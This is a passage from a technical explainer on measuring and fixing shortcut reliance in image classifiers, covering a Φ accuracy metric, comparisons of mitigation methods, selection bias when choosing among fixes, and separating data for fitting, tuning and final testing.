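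$$\Phi = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{object only}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

Training on extra pictures of the clothing alone gave the best results, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 percentage points. It also raised Φ most reliably, especially for the coloured square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. It was less effective against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

Other methods trained the explanation maps directly to highlight the clothing. They raised the share of map weight on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points and shortcut reliance changed less consistently. A map that highlights the right object is therefore poor evidence that a fix worked.

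A rise in Φ may also partly reflect familiarity with the test, since the best method trained the network on the same kind of object-only pictures that the test uses. Accuracy on the shortcut alone can also overstate the shortcut's influence. In the linear example, if the bird is missing and contributes nothing to the score, classifiers with background weights of 0.1 and 0.6 both follow the background almost every time. On conflict pictures, where the bird is present, the first gets 3.6% wrong and the second 21.8%. Paired swaps avoid this problem because they keep the bird in the picture.

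### Separate data for choosing and judging a fix

Dembinsky and colleagues tried each training method at five strengths. In their main results, they report the strength with the highest accuracy on the randomised test pictures, so the gains on those pictures are probably slightly overstated. This matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

The bias grows with the number of options. Suppose an auditor tries 20 fixes that have no effect on the excess, and each estimate has a standard error of 7.6 images, as for fix B. If the estimates are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to remove about 14 excess errors on average. An ordinary significance test on the same images would not correct for picking the best of the 20.

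The auditor needs one set of pictures to fit the fix, another to choose its settings and thresholds, and a third for the final comparison. All versions of the same bird belong in the same set. Otherwise, the fix could learn to recognise individual birds that appear again in the final test.

Small minority groups leave few examples for fitting and testing a fix. In their 2023 experiments, LaBonte and colleagues used half of the validation set for retraining and the other half for choosing settings. On CelebA, each half had about 90 blond men, and the test set used for the final comparison had 180.
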